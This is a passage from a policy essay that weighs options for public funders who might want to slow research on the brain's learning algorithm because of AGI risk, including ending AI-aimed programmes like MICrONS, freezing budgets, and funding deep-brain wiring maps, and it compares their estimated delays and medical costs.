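A funder could cut only the neuroscience whose stated purpose is better AI, rather than try to find every relevant grant. The best example is MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), the IARPA programme that produced the large map of mouse visual cortex.

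*How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, a letter from NIH BRAIN Initiative director John Ngai, traces the programme to IARPA's question in the mid-2010s of whether AI could improve by learning how the brain learns. News reports at the launch in 2016 put the cost at about $100 million. The researchers showed video clips to a mouse and recorded the activity of 76,000 cells in its visual cortex. Then they removed the tissue and traced the wiring among 200,000 cells. With both kinds of data, they could compare what a cell responded to with what it was connected to.

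The main results came out in ten papers in April 2025. They include wiring patterns specific to certain cell types and new details of how some cells reduce a circuit's activity. They don't include the cortex's learning rule. Ngai thinks the answer to IARPA's question is now closer to yes, and he expects the results to inform AI models, but he doesn't name any AI system they have improved.

Flourish may be the exception. A statement on Simplify's *Flourish AI*, a page on a job-listing site, traces the company's concept to MICrONS. It adds that Jacob Vogelstein, who conceived and led the programme, later co-founded Catalio, one of Flourish's investors. Catalio Capital confirms on its site that his brother Joshua, a neuroscience and machine-learning researcher at Johns Hopkins, co-founded Flourish. An investor has an obvious reason to link a start-up to a prestigious programme. Even so, it's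 plausible that the programme's biggest effect on AI will come through the people it brought together rather than the map.

The medical benefits are also indirect so far. Scientists used MICrONS tools to reconstruct a piece of human brain tissue in 2024. MICrONS also led to BRAIN CONNECTS, an NIH effort to map a whole mouse brain. Jain and Lichtman hope that wiring maps will eventually reveal "fingerprints" of neurological and psychiatric diseases. No treatment has come from this work yet, which isn't surprising after only ten years.

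If IARPA had refused to pay for MICrONS because of AI risk, it would have lost a wiring map of a kind Byrnes thinks is fairly safe, and tools that other scientists found useful. It would not have stopped anyone from studying synapses during learning. A project's stated AI aim is therefore a poor sign that it will reveal the learning algorithm.

MICrONS has finished, so a funder would have to look for current programmes. In November 2024, the NIH held a workshop on what the BRAIN Initiative's data and tools could do for research that joins neuroscience and AI (NIH BRAIN Initiative, *NIH BRAIN NeuroAI Workshop 2024 Final Program Book*, 2024). One goal in the workshop's summary is to understand why brains need so little energy (NIH BRAIN Initiative, *Bridging Brains and AI*). The National Science Foundation supports an institute for artificial and natural intelligence, led by Columbia University,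 with a five-year, $20 million grant.

Ending programmes like these would be easy but would miss most of the grants that matter. For example, a joint programme of the NIH and the National Science Foundation for computational neuroscience in general funds Milstein's theory of learning, and an ordinary NINDS grant funds Kerlin's study of dendrites. If openly AI-related programmes supply a tenth of publicly funded progress on the learning algorithm, and other inputs stay the same, ending them would delay the discovery by about three months and powerful AI by about nine days. The actual delays might be shorter, since companies are most likely to replace this kind of research.

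The best argument for this option is that a government that thinks brain-like AGI would be dangerous probably shouldn't be paying people to work towards it, even if the funding makes little difference to when AGI arrives.

### Paying to map the deep brain

Byrnes cares about the order in which discoveries happen as well as when they happen. A funder could try to influence the order without cutting anything, by giving new money to research on the hypothalamus, the brainstem and nearby regions.

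In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, a proposal for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Marblestone and Payne ask Congress to do something like this. They propose giving the National Science Foundation an extra $30 million a year for five years. A temporary non-profit would use the money to map the complete wiring of five brains: those of a male mouse, a female mouse, a prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs, a tree shrew, which is highly territorial, and a naked mole-rat, which lives in cooperative colonies. If voles and mice differ in some small circuit deep in the brain, that circuit might help to explain why voles bond.

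Marblestone and Payne think AI developers need this information because developers are designing training signals largely by trial and error. Mammals have several reward circuits that sometimes compete, and nobody has a complete diagram of them for any species. On the medical side, they suggest that autism, schizophrenia and depression may involve subtle faults in long-range wiring, and point out that the hypothalamus is already a target for obesity drugs.

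They think private investors are unlikely to pay for such a map, because everyone could use it and no company could keep much of the profit. If they're right, public money would have more effect here than anywhere else in this debate. Companies may replace part of what a funder cuts from research on the cortex, but new public funding for research on the hypothalamus probably wouldn't displace private investment.

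Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the cortex's learning rule is 10 years away and a good understanding of social instincts is 20. A cut that delayed the learning rule by 2.5 years would shrink the gap from 10 years to 7.5. Doubling the speed of research on instincts would eliminate the gap. But $30 million a year might not double that speed, because even with a wiring diagram, researchers would still have to find out what the circuits do.

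Marblestone and Payne expect the price of mapping a mouse brain to fall to about $30 million, well under the $100 million given in the Asimov Press essay. They want the first complete map within two years. Both have a stake in the idea. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which sets up organisations of the kind they propose, and Payne runs E11 Bio, which is developing the mapping technology.

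A supporter of delay might object more strongly to the contents of the maps, because they would include the cortex and anyone could download them. The proposal also promises a wiring template for energy-efficient chips and students trained in brain-inspired AI engineering. Someone who doesn't accept Byrnes's exemption for wiring maps could ask for maps of the deep structures alone, though these couldn't trace long-range connections past the edge of the tissue.

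### Declining to expand

The least contentious option is to keep research on the brain's learning algorithms at its present size. Nobody would lose a grant mid-project, and the funder would never have to call good science dangerous.

NIH neuroscience grants grew by about 6% a year between 2008 and 2024. If public money for learning-algorithm research kept growing at that rate, the ten years of work in the model would take about 8.7 years. If the funder held its own funding flat and others made up half of the missing growth, the work would take about 9.3 years. The freeze would therefore delay the discovery by roughly half a year and powerful AI by about 20 days. Some of the past growth was inflation, so these figures overstate the delay.

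A funder could freeze a whole programme without sorting grants, and the BRAIN Initiative is an obvious candidate. If Congress did nothing about the end of the Cures Act money, the programme would shrink by 45% in 2027. The House's 2027 bill contains no direct Cures Act funding, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. But the BRAIN Initiative also runs the project to map a whole mouse brain, so letting it shrink would damage work that Byrnes wants done sooner.

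The NIH's overall budget may be nearly frozen anyway. A bill that a House committee approved in June 2026 would raise it by 0.2%, as Rock-Torcivia reports in *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research* (2026). NINDS would be among the institutes that gain the most.

### Comparing the options

| Option | Delay in finding the rule | Expected delay in powerful AI | Medical loss | Administration |
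|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut 80% of public learning-algorithm research | 2.5 years | 3 months | Probably the largest, but nobody has measured it | Hard: experts must judge applications one by one |
| End programmes with an AI aim | 3 months | 9 days | Small so far | Easy, until programmes change their descriptions |
| Hold learning-algorithm research at its present size | 6 months | 20 days | Smaller, and slow to appear | Easy for a whole programme, hard for one subject |
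| Give new money to deep-brain maps | None | None | None, with possible gains | Easy: one new programme |

All the delays are calculated from the same invented inputs, so comparing rows is more useful than the individual numbers. The broad cut causes about ten times as much delay as ending the AI programmes. Someone who thought q was a half would expect the broad cut to cause a delay of 15 months, and might consider that worth some harm to medicine. If they thought q was one in 100, they would expect a delay of nine days.

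The broad cut would cause administrative delays that are easy to underestimate. Jennifer Troyer, who used to oversee grants at the NIH's genome institute, told NPR about an extra stage of political review that has appeared since 2025, which she called a "black hole". Awards she had approved were stopped after the health department, the budget office or the White House flagged them. A check for AI risk would add another such stage and delay every grant that went through it, including the stroke study.

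### The case for spending more

Many neuroscientists would reject all of these options except the deep-brain maps, because they think governments spend too little on understanding intelligence. David Markowitz, who managed MICrONS at IARPA, makes this case in The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, arguing that the money and talent are too scattered to solve a problem of this size. His example is the map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which he thinks almost didn't happen because it needed three unusual sources of support to come together by luck, including images from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus and tools that MICrONS had developed.

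The expected benefits are partly medical and partly technological. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and AI companies are struggling to find enough electricity, so even a partial explanation of the brain's efficiency could be very valuable. Jennifer French, board chair of the American Brain Coalition, argues in The Transmitter's report on the letter to Congress that patients won't get future treatments if nobody pays for today's research. The history of the stroke device supports her argument, though it doesn't show how much research on learning is needed to help patients.

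People who want delay can accept nearly all of this. They worry about understanding intelligence because they agree it would be enormously useful. The disagreement is over whether humanity will be ready to use the knowledge safely, and neither the fruit fly map nor the electricity bill is evidence on that question. Markowitz's example does suggest that public money is hardest to replace when research is expensive and its results are given away. The fly map needed rare funders for those reasons, while a learning rule that made AI ten times cheaper to run would easily find investors.
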